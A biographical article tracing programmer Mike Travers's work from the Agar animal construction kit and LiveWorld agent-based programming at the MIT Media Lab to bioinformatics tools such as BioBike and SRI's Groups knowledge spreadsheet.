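# Mike Travers (mtraven): career from the MIT Media Lab to the Omniorthogonal blog

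## Early work at MIT, 1986 to 1991

Mike Travers is a programmer who earned a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 1996 and went on to write scientific software. Online he goes by mtraven, a name readers today are most likely to see on his blog, Omniorthogonal, or in arguments with the rationalists, the online community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Long before that, he was writing programs that imitated animals. The question behind them, how sensible behaviour can come from many simple parts, occupied him through his doctorate.

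### The Media Lab and the Vivarium

Travers finished his bachelor's degree in 1986, shortly after the Media Lab opened its new building. The lab's founder, Nicholas Negroponte, believed that television, telephones, publishing, film and computing were converging, and he charged companies for a close look at his researchers' work on that convergence. In *The Media Lab*, Brand (1987) gives the lab's rule as "Demo or Die", meaning that researchers had to support an idea by showing it work at least once.

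Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, was one of two older men at the Lab who shaped Travers's work there. He was finishing *The Society of Mind*, in which he argued that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Brand heard him explain this to visiting Apple vice presidents by telling them that they did not know how to walk. Minsky meant that some part of the brain handles walking, and that this part does not need information about whether the person is going home or to work.

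Seymour Papert approached the subject through education. His view, constructionism, is that people learn best by building things they can inspect and share. In Logo, his programming language for children, the child steers a "turtle" around the screen with commands such as "forward" and "right", which are relative to where the turtle is. By early 1986 his group had put about 100 computers into the Hennigan School in Boston, for 220 children. On a visit there, Brand came across "Mike Travers from the Vivarium group", who was watching a boy make a stick figure walk across a screen. Travers remarked that the boy had "discovered transformational geometry".

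Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, began the Vivarium project at MIT and Apple in 1986, according to Travers's doctoral thesis, *Programming with Agents* (1996). Kay took the idea from Ann Marion's Aquarium, an interactive fish-tank program. He wanted schoolchildren to design their own animals and release them into a shared simulated world. Travers later sketched how this might look in 1998. In his sketch, a girl called Irene notices that her raccoon, Roger, eats without washing his food. She stops him, rewinds the record of his activity to find the agents responsible, and adds new ones for finding water and dunking the food. Others on the project worked on graphics, while Travers worked on the language that children like Irene would use to program their animals' behavior.

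That work became his master's thesis, *Agar* (Travers, 1989), which Minsky supervised and Apple paid for. Its title page lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from MIT, dated 1986. He signed the thesis on 27 October 1988 for a degree dated February 1989, but the title page of his doctoral thesis dates the master's to 1988 and calls it a Master of Science in Visual Studies. He was probably counting from the year he finished the work.

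### Agar: an animal construction kit

Travers named the system after the medium on which microbiologists grow cultures. He defined an animal construction kit as a system that lets a novice programmer assemble artificial animals from ready-made parts (sensors, muscles, bits of computation) and provides a world where they live alongside other species. He wanted one mainly for scientific reasons. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, had long speculated about the mechanisms behind what they saw but had no good way to build a complicated mechanism and see whether it worked.

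Travers relied most on Niko Tinbergen's 1951 model, which pictured behaviour as a hierarchy of centres, with reproduction at the top, fighting and mating below it, and single muscle movements at the bottom. "Drive energy" flowed down the hierarchy wherever a particular stimulus, such as the red belly of a male stickleback, let it through. By the late 1950s the idea had fallen into disrepute, partly because a theorist could invent a drive to explain any behaviour. Richard Dawkins revived the hierarchy in 1976 by treating the links between centres as control instead of energy. Travers found that his own final design closely matched Tinbergen's scheme. The activation that agents pass to one another corresponds to drive, and the reading of sensors corresponds to the stimulus that lets drive through.

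He reached the final design by way of several others. BrainWorks, the earliest, let a user wire up a turtle's nervous system on screen, connecting two eyes and a touch bumper to three motor neurons. The first Agar, 0-Agar, replaced the on-off neurons with agents whose activation ran from 0 to 1. The activation A of agent a at time t was

A(a, t) = h · Σ w · A(a′, t − 1) + (1 − h) · A(a, t − 1)

where the sum runs over the agents a′ that feed into a, w is the weight of each connection, and h sets how quickly a responds. With h at 0.2 and no input, an agent keeps 80 per cent of its activation at each step and so fades gradually. The trouble was that a plain condition such as "food on the left and no wall ahead" turned into a tangle of weights and extra agents. 1-Agar used rules that left tokens in named memories, which made it slow and its timing awkward. In 2-Agar agents were ordinary subroutines,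 run one after another, so an agent early in the list could suppress a later one but never the reverse.

In 3-Agar, the version at the centre of the thesis, each agent is a single if-then rule with a gate. The "if" part usually reads a sensor. The "do" part moves the body, or raises or lowers the activation of other agents. On each cycle, the gate adds up the activation received from elsewhere and determines whether the rule runs. To make an animal, the user chooses a world, defines the animal's senses and movements, and then writes its agents.

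Travers let sensors detect only what lay near the simulated animal, on the principle that real animals have no map of the world to consult. He openly made one exception by giving his simulated ants constant access to the direction of the nest. He defended this as a stand-in for the sun-compass navigation and landmark learning of real ants, which he did not try to simulate.

When many rules run in parallel, several may send commands to the same muscle at once. In 3-Agar, one agent can inhibit another to prevent this. Otherwise, the agent that controls the muscle merges the commands by a method its author has chosen: adding them up, taking the first to arrive, or taking the one with the highest priority. The ants' turning agent adds its commands, while their forward agent uses priority. In the program listing, a normal step has priority 1, following a trail has 3, another ant in the way has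 4, and a wall has 5. The commands for a wall and for another ant both set the distance to zero, so either one overrides a command to keep walking.

### One ant finds food

The ants were Agar's most elaborate simulation, with about 40 agents in each animal. By default, an ant that is outside the nest and carrying nothing darts forward 20 units at a time, while its forward agent suppresses its turning agent. On each cycle there is a one-in-twenty chance that the forward agent also suppresses itself. The turning agent then takes over for a while, and the ant turns, sweeping its sensors across new ground.

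When the ant wanders within 150 units of food, its long-range sensor detects that food is near but not in which direction. The sensor activates an agent called food-search, which turns the ant around if the sensor detects *no* food. While the ant stays in range, food-search does nothing. But food-search has hysteresis, a setting that keeps an agent active for some time after its activation has stopped, so it can still turn the ant around when the ant wanders out of range. If the ant finds nothing more before the hysteresis runs out, it goes back to wandering.

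Sooner or later the food comes within reach of two shorter-range sensors, which face forward on either side of the head. Another agent now suppresses random turning and cuts the step from 20 units to 6. The left sensor adds a turn of 10 degrees to the left, the right sensor 10 degrees to the right, and when both detect the food the turns cancel and the ant walks straight at it. (The listing gives the slow step and the normal step the same priority, and Travers supplies no rule for ties.)

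Once the ant has food in its pincers, the searching rules no longer apply and the trail-laying agents start up. There is no separate variable to record that the ant is going home, because carrying food already indicates that. Travers's slogan for this was "Let the world be your state". On the way back the ant leaves an odour trail that fades. Other ants follow the trail out, with a sensor on each side of it, and mark it again as they return. When the food is gone they stop marking the trail, and it evaporates.

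### Turtles, and an argument about AI

Travers also let BrainWorks turtles evolve. He replaced their neurons with a table of numbers linking senses to movements, and gave each turtle a store of energy that fell when it moved and rose when it ate. A turtle whose energy fell below zero died. Offspring inherited the table with small random changes. Over long runs the population got better at catching food, then stopped improving because the world was too simple for cleverer behavior to help.

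The turtles did evolve ways to exploit his programming errors. The program subtracted energy in proportion to distance moved, but one strain moved backwards, which made the distance negative, so every step added energy. Another strain exploited the rules for reproduction. Travers had assumed that a parent would always have more energy than it gave its young, but both figures could mutate. Some parents gave away more than they had and died at once with negative energy, leaving a child with enough energy to do the same. This strain arose during an overnight run and multiplied until the computer ran out of memory and crashed.

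Travers also meant Agar to support an argument about artificial intelligence. Minsky had suggested that a mind might have an A-brain, which deals with the world, and a B-brain, which deals only with the A-brain. Travers thought AI researchers had worked almost entirely on the B-brain, on planning and reasoning with symbols, and had assumed that something else would connect the symbols to the world. He sided with Phil Agre and David Chapman, who held that people mostly act by responding to their situation and seldom compute a plan in advance. He had less patience with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger to attack AI as a whole. Travers replied that artificial intelligence must be possible because natural intelligence exists, and that a theory built from mechanisms like Minsky's escapes most of the philosophers' objections.

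It was unclear how far the approach could extend from insects to more complex animals. Travers tried applying it to Frans de Waal's account of Dandy, a chimpanzee who walked past some buried grapefruit without glancing at them and came back for them when the other apes were dozing. Dandy seemed to be reasoning about what the others knew. Travers proposed a simpler mechanism, in which Dandy could replay a recording of earlier thefts without acting on it, and an agent blocked any action leading to hunger. He never built this, and it relies heavily on a learning mechanism that he assumes.

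The ants are good evidence for the more modest claim that simple rules tied closely to the world can produce insect-like behaviour, although Travers compared them with real ants through descriptions and drawings, not measurements. He made less progress toward the Vivarium's own aim. Only BrainWorks could be programmed graphically. Animals in 3-Agar had to be written in Lisp, unlike Irene's raccoon, and Travers left trials with real users for later. He returned to the problem in his doctoral thesis, with a visual environment called LiveWorld.

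### Two papers on interfaces

Between the two theses, Travers published on related subjects. *A Visual Representation for Knowledge Structures* (Travers, 1989) deals with how to show a body of stored knowledge on a screen. It appeared in the proceedings of Hypertext '89, held in Pittsburgh that November. He had met a similar difficulty in *Agar*, where he complained that diagrams of programs, which ought to be easier to follow than text, become harder to read than text as they grow. The conference listing does not name a laboratory, so it is not clear whether he did the work for the 1989 paper at MIT.

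Travers's work moved from animals to office workers with Borning and Travers (1991), *Two approaches to casual interaction over computer and video networks*, which is about how colleagues who are not in the same room can keep up the unplanned contact that an office provides. Without that contact, they can lose much of their informal conversation. Li and Mantei (1992), in *Working Together, Virtually*, cite a finding that half of informal conversation at work is opportunistic, prompted, for instance, by the sight of another person.

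*Two approaches to casual interaction over computer and video networks*, which Travers wrote with the computer scientist Alan Borning, describes two systems in use at EuroPARC, Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. Polyscope sent still images of people around the building to their colleagues' screens, and a user could go from an image to a live audio and video connection. Vrooms, a reworking of Polyscope meant to fix some of its social and interface problems, added virtual rooms. A person began a conversation by entering a room and ended it by leaving. The paper cites precedents for this idea, including Rooms, a system for dividing a computer's windows among several workspaces, and TinyMUD, an online multi-user game. Travers's post at EuroPARC and how long he held it are undocumented.

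Because of privacy concerns, Borning and Travers kept the video images in Vrooms small so that a permanently open channel would intrude less. Polyscope users could also request symmetry, which let them see whoever was looking at them, but they almost never did. Li and Mantei suspected that users had not noticed how unequal the exchange was, and argued that a shared virtual office should enforce reciprocity whether or not anyone asks for it.

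## The 1996 doctoral thesis, Programming with Agents

A child who wants to make a video game needs several objects that move at once and respond to one another. In 1996 few programming environments for beginners supported this. Travers thought this was partly because engineers had built the first computers to solve mathematical problems, and programming languages still treated a program as a calculation or a list of steps. In his doctoral thesis he looked for a language better suited to what he called animate systems, meaning simulated worlds of independent, interacting graphic actors.

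Travers proposed building programs out of agents, by which he meant simple program parts to be understood as if they were alive, with a purpose and some autonomy. He adapted the word from Minsky's Society of Mind. Software companies were by then using it for anything from alarm clocks to programs that moved between computers on a network, and he complained that it had lost almost all meaning.

### Supervisors, readers and two earlier papers

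Travers submitted the thesis on 3 May 1996. His supervisors were Minsky and Mitchel Resnick, a Media Lab professor who worked on education. Travers credited Resnick with getting the work "focused and finished". The readers were Pattie Maes, also of the Media Lab, who had devised a method for simulated creatures to select their actions, and Alan Kay, by then at Apple. The title page gives the degree as Doctor of Philosophy. MIT's online catalogue mistakenly lists Travers (1996), *Programming with agents new metaphors for thinking about computation*, as an M.S. thesis, but his master's thesis was *Agar*.

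He also thanked the Narrative Intelligence reading group, which he described as "suitably underground". Its members included Amy Bruckman, Warren Sack, Carol Strohecker and Marc Davis. He and Davis wrote *Programming with Characters* (Travers and Davis, 1993) for a workshop on intelligent user interfaces in Orlando. It was based on a prototype called Nose Goblins, in which agents kept a graphic design in order, for example by lining up the edges of two buttons. When one agent spoiled another's work, the program showed the conflict as a comic strip, with cartoon characters who ended up angry, and left the user to settle it. It stored the decision for the next such case. Goals, conflicts between agents and comic strips reappear in the thesis.

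The second paper, *Recursive Interfaces for Reactive Objects* (Travers, 1994), appeared at a conference in Boston on human factors in computing. Judging by its title, it was probably an early account of LiveWorld, the environment of nested boxes that Travers built for the thesis.

### The metaphors in programming

Before designing anything, Travers spent two chapters arguing that programmers already depend on metaphor. He started from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that people understand abstract subjects by mapping them onto familiar ones, as when they describe anger as a hot fluid and "blow off steam". Programmers need such mappings more than most people because nobody can see what happens inside a computer. They "push" values onto a "stack" and collect "garbage", and soon stop noticing that these words are metaphors.

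The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected such metaphors. He thought computing was so new that people should approach it with a blank mind and formal mathematics, and he told teachers never to describe programs as if they were people. Travers replied that mathematicians use metaphors too, when they say that a function has a slope or is well behaved. That is true, but it does not show that metaphors help, and the evidence he cites on that point is mixed. Mayer found that beginners did better on tests after learning to picture a computer's input and output as ticket windows and its memory as a scoreboard. In another study, students who had learned that a variable is like a box thought that copying a 2 from box A to box B would leave A empty. Neither experiment tested comparisons between programs and living things.

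For that comparison he went back to Alan Turing, who introduced his theoretical machine in 1936 by describing a human clerk who reads symbols on squared paper and passes from one "state of mind" to another. Travers thought this left computing with a very limited idea of life, because the clerk acts but has no goals of his own and doesn't interact with anything beyond the paper. Most later styles of programming kept some version of the clerk. A list of commands implies a single unnamed listener, while object-oriented programming has many, since its programs consist of objects that send each other messages. Functional programming, which builds everything from mathematical functions, has no actors at all.

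Travers thought this might explain why object-oriented programming had become popular and functional programming had not. He did not test the idea against more ordinary explanations, such as which languages companies had already adopted. His more practical evidence came from Playground, an earlier system for simulated worlds in which every property of an object computed its own next value. A user had to write separate formulas for an object's horizontal and vertical positions instead of telling it to go forward ten steps, and Playground's designers eventually had to add commands.

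Travers drew on psychology to explain what makes something seem alive. Albert Michotte had shown people abstract shapes moving on a screen. If one shape touched another and the second moved off at once, viewers saw a collision, but if there was a delay, they thought the second shape had moved by itself. When Jean Piaget asked a child why the wind might be able to feel, the child answered, "Because it is it that blows." Travers took three properties from such work: autonomy (starting an action), purposefulness (aiming at a goal) and reactivity (responding to the surroundings). He considered explicit goals the most important technique for giving programs these properties. If part of a program includes a test of what it is supposed to achieve, the system can determine when to run it, whether it worked and whether another part has undone the result.

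### LiveWorld

Everything in LiveWorld is a box with a name. A box can hold a value, other boxes, or both. A turtle, for example, is a box containing smaller boxes for its colour, position and heading. A turtle also has a picture, so LiveWorld keeps graphic objects in a "theatre" with two views: a stage that shows the pictures and a cast that shows the boxes. As the user drags a turtle's picture, the numbers in its position boxes change.

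The user makes another turtle by cloning the first, which becomes the new turtle's prototype. When the clone lacks a value, it looks it up in its prototype. If the user paints the prototype red, the clone turns red too, unless it has a colour of its own. Travers admitted that this was odd, since people don't expect a neighbour's car to change colour when they repaint their own. It also made deletion awkward. If an anteater in a simulation ate the ant from which the user had cloned all the others, the remaining ants would lose their common definition, and the anteater's sensor would refer to a prototype that no longer existed. To prevent this, Travers kept prototypes in a separate theatre from the simulation.

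Sensors are also boxes, and LiveWorld recalculates their values as the world changes, much as a spreadsheet recalculates its cells. One kind of sensor detects whether anything is in a triangular area of the stage. The user can open it to widen the triangle or make it respond only to certain objects, such as ovals.

To make an object act by itself, the user drops an "anima" into one of its methods, which are short programs that belong to the object. LiveWorld then runs that method repeatedly, alongside all the other animas and whatever the user is doing. A user can push an obstacle in front of a moving turtle, or rewrite the turtle's behaviour, without stopping anything. Travers put the process inside the procedure, rather than running the procedure inside a process as other systems usually do, so that the procedure would seem to have its own source of energy.

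Travers had not wanted to build all this, and wrote that he was annoyed and somewhat puzzled that children could not already buy something like it.

### Simple agents and their conflicts

The simplest kind of agent in the thesis is a method with an anima inside it. Two of these agents can walk a turtle in a circle, one moving it forward and the other turning it. Travers then added a third, which backs the turtle away and turns it around when it touches a rectangle. When this happens, the third agent conflicts with the first over the turtle's position and with the second over its heading. If LiveWorld ran the agents one after another, the last to run would override the others, and their order is arbitrary.

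He solved this by splitting each cycle in two. In the first half, every agent runs but nothing changes. When an agent sets a slot (a box that holds a property, such as heading), LiveWorld records the new value as a proposal, along with the agent that made it. In the second half, LiveWorld updates each slot that has a proposal. If a slot has several, LiveWorld uses the one from the agent with the highest "urgency", a number stored with each agent.

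Suppose the turtle has a heading of 90 degrees when it touches the rectangle. The turning agent proposes 100 and the bouncing agent proposes 270. The heading becomes 270 because the bouncing agent has an urgency of 1 and the other agents have 0. If the urgencies are equal, LiveWorld can draw a small picture of what each agent would do alone and ask the user to choose. It can then adjust the urgencies so that it resolves the same conflict automatically next time. A programmer can also replace the rule for a slot, for instance by averaging the proposed headings.

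The method has two drawbacks. An agent that sets a slot and reads it again in the same cycle gets the old value. LiveWorld also settles each slot separately, so an agent's value may be used for position but not for heading. Travers suggested that one might regard this as a compromise, but a turtle that backs away from a wall without turning will soon reach it again.

### Goal agents

A goal agent consists of a test and an action that runs until the test is true. Its box shows a smiling face when the goal is met and a frown when it is not. In one example, an actor called Opus has the goal of touching nothing. Whenever another object overlaps him, his agent moves him 20 pixels in a random direction, so a user can chase him around the stage with a turtle.

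Goal agents are poorly suited to tasks whose steps must happen in order. Travers took an example from Nils Nilsson in which a robot must line up with a bar, approach it and grab it. Nilsson wrote this as a list of rules whose order determined which one applied. Travers's version needs five agents and has nothing to coordinate them, so each has to check the state of the others. The agent for the first movement must confirm that none of the other four goals has been reached, and every extra step makes the checks longer.

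### Dynamic Agents

Dynamic Agents, the most powerful of the languages, adds managers. It has three parts:

- A task states a job, which may be a goal to reach or an action to take.
- An agent carries out one task.
- A template tells the system how to handle a whole class of tasks, usually by turning them into simpler ones.

The template for "get-to", for example, applies to any creature and any place. Its goal is for the creature to touch the place. Until that happens, the system repeatedly turns the creature towards the place and then moves it forward 10 units. Because the creature turns before every move, it can follow a moving target.

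On each cycle the system starts from a top agent called "god" and works down through the managers to the workers, the only agents that can change the world. An "and" manager runs all its subordinates at once and succeeds only if they all do. A "script" manager runs them in order, and a "try" manager does the same but stops at the first success.

Conflicts over a slot work much as before, except that a number between 0 and 1, called determination, takes the place of urgency. An "and" manager passes its full determination to each subordinate. A manager that needs only one success divides its determination among the subordinates that have not yet failed, so the remaining ones grow stronger as others drop out. Travers used this to solve equations such as

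F = 32 + 1.8 · C

which links temperatures in Fahrenheit and centigrade. An agent can make the equation true by changing either F or C. If the user has just set F, the user's action holds that slot with a determination of 1, and the method that changes F fails. The other method then gets the full determination and sets C to (F − 32) / 1.8.

The same determination values can give a creature something like a temperament. In one example, a turtle has to reach a goal and also avoid touching anything, with a barrier in the way. It goes straight through the barrier if reaching the goal has the higher determination, and ends up going around if avoiding contact does. In another example, modelled on Minsky's account of a child playing with blocks, one agent builds a tower while another, with a determination of 0.9, tries to wreck it. The wrecker can occasionally take over the hand when the builder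 is not moving it, and Travers called these "unconscious destructive urges" a feature.

### The ant, cycle by cycle

Travers also rebuilt Agar's ant in a much simpler form, without a nest or trails. The ant has three goals in a fixed order: to have no food underneath it (which it achieves by eating), to touch no walls, and to find food. The manager is an "and-script", which takes the goals one at a time but requires each to stay satisfied after it moves on to the next. If the ant starts on bare ground, away from any wall, with food ahead and to the left, the first two goals are already satisfied, so the script moves on to finding food.

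1. There is no food under the ant, so the first goal is already met.
2. The ant is not touching a wall, so the second is met too.
3. The ant is not on food, so the third goal is not met and the system creates agents to search for it. The first search method moves the ant forward if both eyes detect food. Only the left eye does, so the method fails.
4. The second method needs only the left eye. It turns the ant 10 degrees to the left.
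5. The search begins again with the first method. Once both eyes detect the food, that method moves the ant forward 10 units.

If neither eye detects anything, the last method turns the ant by a random amount and moves it forward 20 units. If the ant hits a wall on the way, the second goal is no longer true, so the and-script fails. The system then goes back to the start of the list and reaches the agent that backs the ant away from the wall and turns it.

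When the ant steps onto the food, the third goal is met but the first no longer is, so the ant eats until the food is gone and then starts searching again. Travers noted that the whole list can never be satisfied because the first and third goals contradict each other, but this is no drawback for an ant. With an ordinary script, which stops checking a goal once it has been met, the ant could get stuck in its search and wander off the screen. A single word in the program puts the actions in sequence, which Agar had no real support for.

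### Where it fell short

Determination settles a conflict only when two agents set the same slot. Travers illustrated this limit with two rectangles, one of which has to stay inside the other. If the user makes the inner one too large, the agents change different slots and keep undoing each other's goals, and both rectangles slide left until they leave the stage. In early versions he tried letting agents take back their actions and adding a supervisor, modeled on Minsky's B-brain, to watch for loops, but he dropped both because they were too hard to fit into the system.

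Another problem was the number of agents, which can reach 70 in the graphic version of the temperature converter. A label for a penguin repellent, with four graphic elements, needs about 22 tasks from the user and typically produces around 100 agents. To make this easier to follow, Travers had the system draw comic strips that leave out every cycle in which nothing visible happens, which cut one run of the converter from 14 panels to 6. He still admitted that Dynamic Agents, a language that grew out of a wish to help beginners, was "somewhat hard to understand".

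The metaphor of agents as people also fit imperfectly, because the system creates agents as needed and discards them afterwards. Travers called this a callous way (his word was "callow") to treat beings the user is supposed to see as people. He considered having managers recruit agents from a permanent pool instead, but that would have required him to explain the pool as well.

Agentsheets, Repenning's tool for building visual simulations, also used large numbers of autonomous agents that communicate with each other, and arranged them in a grid. As Travers described it, a designer first programs a set of building blocks around one metaphor, such as flow, and the user then assembles them without dealing with the underlying programming language. This division spares beginners much difficulty, but it limits them to what the designer has thought of. In LiveWorld, Travers wanted users to be able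 to open and change every object. He also listed KidSim and ToonTalk, two other programming systems for children, as related work.

LiveWorld users could do some of their work by copying ready-made parts and dropping them into place, but writing a new method or template still required Lisp, as with Agar. The only novice work among Travers's examples is a video game in which two players drive each other back by shooting fruit. A beginner made it from a library of prepared behaviours, "with assistance". Travers described no trial that compared agents with an ordinary language, and he listed the question of what novices could do with agents first among his directions for further research.

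## Software and informatics work after MIT

In his thesis, Travers wanted beginners to write their own programs. BioLingua, a programming system he and three colleagues described in 2005, had a similar aim for biologists new to programming. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists no papers by him between 1994, when he presented LiveWorld, and the BioLingua paper. His jobs in the first years after his doctorate remain unconfirmed.

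### BioBike

Jeff Shrager started the project partly because he was tired of programming for his colleagues. He had trained in computer science and psychology, and in 2000 he volunteered in a plant biology laboratory to study photosynthetic bacteria. Shrager (2007) recalls in *The evolution of BioBike* that within a year his colleagues there had him programming again. He reasoned that if biologists learned to program, he could return to laboratory work.

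Shrager and JP Massar, a software engineer, built a system that biologists could program through a web browser, and put it online in 2002 as BioLingua. Shrager credits the prototype to Massar and himself, with later help from several other engineers. Jeff Elhai, a biologist with some programming experience, then designed a simpler language for it called BioLite. The system eventually became BioBike. Travers was the second of four authors on *BioLingua* (2005) and the fifth of eight on a 2009 paper about BioBike.

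BioBike stores each gene, organism or biological concept as a frame, a record with named slots that can point to other frames. The frame for metabolism, for example, has a slot for related genes, and each gene has a slot for its organism. The boxes in LiveWorld had much the same structure. *Deductive Biocomputing* (2007) reports that BioBike also gave access to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and to common tools such as BLAST, which searches for similar sequences. The paper describes connecting BioBike to a theorem prover, which could fetch biological facts from it during a proof.

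BioBike users wrote commands in versions of Lisp adapted to biology. A user could write a new function, and everyone else could then use it. Shrager contrasted this with Amazon's website, where a customer can add a book review but cannot change how the search works. Travers had wanted LiveWorld users to have freedom similar to that of BioBike users.

### A search for long genes

On 21 October 2004, a biologist in Michigan with very little programming experience asked the BioBike team for help. He was looking for housekeeping genes, which keep a cell's basic functions going, in the bacterium *Anabaena* 7120. He wanted only those longer than 3,000 base pairs. He had loaded the genome and found the frame for metabolism, but he couldn't filter the genes by length. One mistake was writing `(length > 3000)`, as in ordinary arithmetic, instead of `(> length 3000)`, since Lisp puts the comparison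 first.

Shrager replied with a program that subtracted each gene's start position from its end position, ignoring the sign. It found 176 long genes. A second program, which measured each gene's sequence directly, found 172, and he was not sure why. He had forgotten that bacterial genomes are circular. If a gene crosses the point where the numbering begins, its start and end positions are far apart even when the gene is short, which presumably explains the four extra genes.

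Keeping only the genes linked to metabolism cut Shrager's first list to 17. He also suggested starting from the list of related genes in the metabolism frame, but this included genes from another bacterium, *Synechocystis*. Massar sent a way around that the next day:

1. He defined a function, `is-a7120-gene`, that checks whether a gene's organism is *Anabaena* 7120.
2. He took the genes related to metabolism and stored them as `housekeeping-genes`.
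3. He removed every gene that failed the check and stored the rest as `a7120-housekeeping-genes`.

The length test could then run on a list from the right organism.

CLiki's *BioBike*, a page on a wiki for Lisp programmers, describes the ideal as biologists writing their own programs with little or no help from software engineers. Elhai told the Michigan biologist that he had got surprisingly far alone, but finishing the job took just over a day and three experts. Elhai also worried about biologists needing expert help. When Massar suggested the Lisp commands MAPCARNN and LAMBDA, Elhai replied that they would "certainly blow first-time users away" and admitted that he had needed to look up MAPCARNN himself.

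The programmers had to learn some biology as well. Massar had to ask what housekeeping genes were. Another computer scientist worked through a problem about plasmodium, the organism that causes malaria, and only afterwards asked what a plasmodium was.

### Groups, a spreadsheet for biology

Travers's next system let biologists do some of this work without writing Lisp. He built it with Shrager and other colleagues in the Bioinformatics Research Group at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. It was part of Pathway Tools, SRI's software for databases of genes and metabolism, and biologists could use it on the BioCyc website.

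Travers, Paley and colleagues (2013) called Groups a knowledge spreadsheet. They had noticed that scientists already did much of their programming in spreadsheets. An ordinary spreadsheet works well for numbers but treats a gene's name as a string of letters. In Groups, a cell can contain a database object that represents the gene, so the software can follow its links to other objects.

Suppose a biologist has a list of genes from the bacterium *E. coli* and wants to find out what controls them.

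1. The biologist imports the list from a text file, or saves the results of a search. Groups makes a table with one gene in each row.
2. From a menu of transformations, the biologist chooses the one for regulators. Groups adds a column showing the proteins that switch each gene on or off. A cell can hold several of them.
3. With one click, the biologist turns that column into a new table, in which each regulator appears only once. A second column shows which of the original genes it controls.

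Other transformations go from genes to the metabolic pathways they take part in, or from a chemical to the reactions that produce it. Another shortens a list by replacing genes with the protein complex they help build, so the eight genes for parts of the enzyme ATP synthase become a single entry. Converting all 2,422 *E. coli* metabolites to their pathways took less than a second.

Groups offers enrichment analysis, which helps identify the regulators that matter in a long list. An experiment might find 200 genes whose activity has changed, and some regulators will control a few of them by chance. For each regulator, Groups calculates the probability that a random set of the same number of genes would contain at least as many of the regulator's targets, and it keeps the regulators for which this probability is low. The user can also correct for the number of regulators tested, since testing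 hundreds will produce some low probabilities by chance.

Travers and colleagues also chose the design to reduce the number of links needed between tools. Pathway Tools already had separate tools for finding, analysing and displaying sets of objects. Connecting every pair of ten such tools would take 45 links, but only ten are needed if each tool can read and write a group.

### Old ideas and old code

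Several parts of Groups draw on Travers's earlier work. Its closest predecessor was a table tool prototyped in BioBike. Travers and colleagues cite his collection of BioBike code for this tool, which suggests that he wrote it, though they do not say so. To save a table, Groups converts its objects to text with a utility from mtlisp, a collection of Travers's Lisp code that they date to 1994, when he was still at MIT.

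He also wrote WuWei, the toolkit that made the tables interactive on the web. It relies on continuations, which are saved points where a program can resume, and gives each one a web address. When the user clicks a link, the program on the server resumes from that point. WuWei can also add a row or column without reloading the page.

The choice of a spreadsheet, which displays the data prominently, also fits his complaint in *Agar* about large diagrams of programs. In many scientific tools, users program by wiring boxes together on screen. Travers and colleagues objected that these diagrams work poorly for complicated tasks and show the program when the user wants to see the data.

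### Who used it

Travers had put off trials with real users in *Agar* and his doctoral thesis, but Groups had hundreds of users. On 18 February 2013, 748 people outside SRI had at least one saved group on BioCyc, and 68 had created or edited one in the previous 30 days. Of the 748, 331 had only one group, and 597 had no group with more than one column. Since transformations work by adding columns, most people seem to have used Groups mainly to keep lists. These counts may understate how much people used transformations, because they leave out deleted groups and a user can turn a computed column into a new list.

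The team also invited about 1,200 users to take a survey. It received 96 replies and analysed those from the 43 people who used Groups at least occasionally. Thirty people, 77 per cent of those who answered the question, agreed that Groups let biologists do work that would otherwise need a programmer. Six had used it for analyses that led to internal or external publications. One found the interface "not that intuitive", while another needed only the tutorial video.

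These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small number of people who chose to reply, and the analysis excluded people who had tried Groups and given up. The survey also did not test whether users make fewer mistakes in Groups than in an ordinary spreadsheet. Travers and colleagues offered that only as a hypothesis, though it is plausible because choosing "regulators" from a menu leaves less room for error than writing a formula.

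### Comparing two maps of metabolism

Travers had a smaller part in a comparison of two databases of metabolic pathways, SRI's MetaCyc and the widely used KEGG. Biologists use both to predict which chemical reactions an organism can carry out from its genome, so reactions missing from the database may also be missing from the prediction. For *A systematic comparison of the MetaCyc and KEGG pathway databases* (2013), Altman, Travers and colleagues downloaded the KEGG data through BioBike. Travers wrote the software that loaded the data into a new database with the same structure as MetaCyc, so the team could query both in the same way.

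| | MetaCyc | KEGG | Found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical compounds | 11,991 | 15,161 | 5,120 |
| Reactions | 10,262 | 8,692 | 3,895 |
| Reactions that belong to a pathway | 6,348 | 6,174 | 1,961 |
| Small pathways | 1,846 | 179 | not counted |
| Large pathways | 296 | 237 | not counted |
| Average reactions in a large pathway | 14.24 | 28.84 | not applicable |

(The abstract gives KEGG 16,586 compounds. The lower figure is probably right, because it agrees with the paper's count of compounds that take part in no reaction.)

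The hard part was deciding when two entries described the same reaction, since the databases often use different names. The team wrote each reaction as a list of numbers, negative for the compounds it consumes and positive for those it produces. They then compared two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = |a · b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical reactions score 1. Two reactions that combine the same two compounds but make different products score 2/3, which is above the team's threshold of 0.6. So in most cases the team also required the entries to share an enzyme, an official enzyme number or the name of the enzyme's activity.

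The team checked the matches by examining 68 MetaCyc reactions that had a link to KEGG and 68 that did not. Six of the links were wrong, and nine of the unlinked reactions had a counterpart in KEGG. Altman and colleagues put the overall accuracy at 78 per cent, apparently by subtracting both error rates from 100. That figure is too low, because 121 of the 136 reactions, or 89 per cent, were classified correctly. They also estimated that as many as 1,636 shared reactions remained to be found. Even if all of these were found, each database would have many reactions that the other lacked.

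KEGG also combines reactions from many organisms into large pathways called maps, while each of MetaCyc's small pathways describes a route that researchers have found in a particular organism. KEGG showed its methane map as present in a common strain of *E. coli*, with 23 reactions marked, although the strain does not produce methane. Altman and colleagues concluded that MetaCyc was better for predicting an organism's pathways, and KEGG's maps for seeing everything that might happen to a given chemical.

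They worked at the institute that produces MetaCyc and, as they disclosed, earned money from commercial licences for Pathway Tools, so they were not neutral judges. They also used only the data available through KEGG's web service, which omitted some information that KEGG supplied in other files, such as whether a reaction is reversible. The counts of reactions and pathways are less open to this objection than the comparison of how much detail each database records.

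### Collaborative Drug Discovery and Hyperphor

By November 2012 Travers was developing software at Collaborative Drug Discovery, according to the author note on his essay *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, published that month. Both SRI papers came out the following year and list him under SRI. He had probably done most of that work before changing jobs, since the KEGG data dated from February 2012 and he was already an author of a 2012 paper on MetaCyc. He could also have worked for both organizations for a time.

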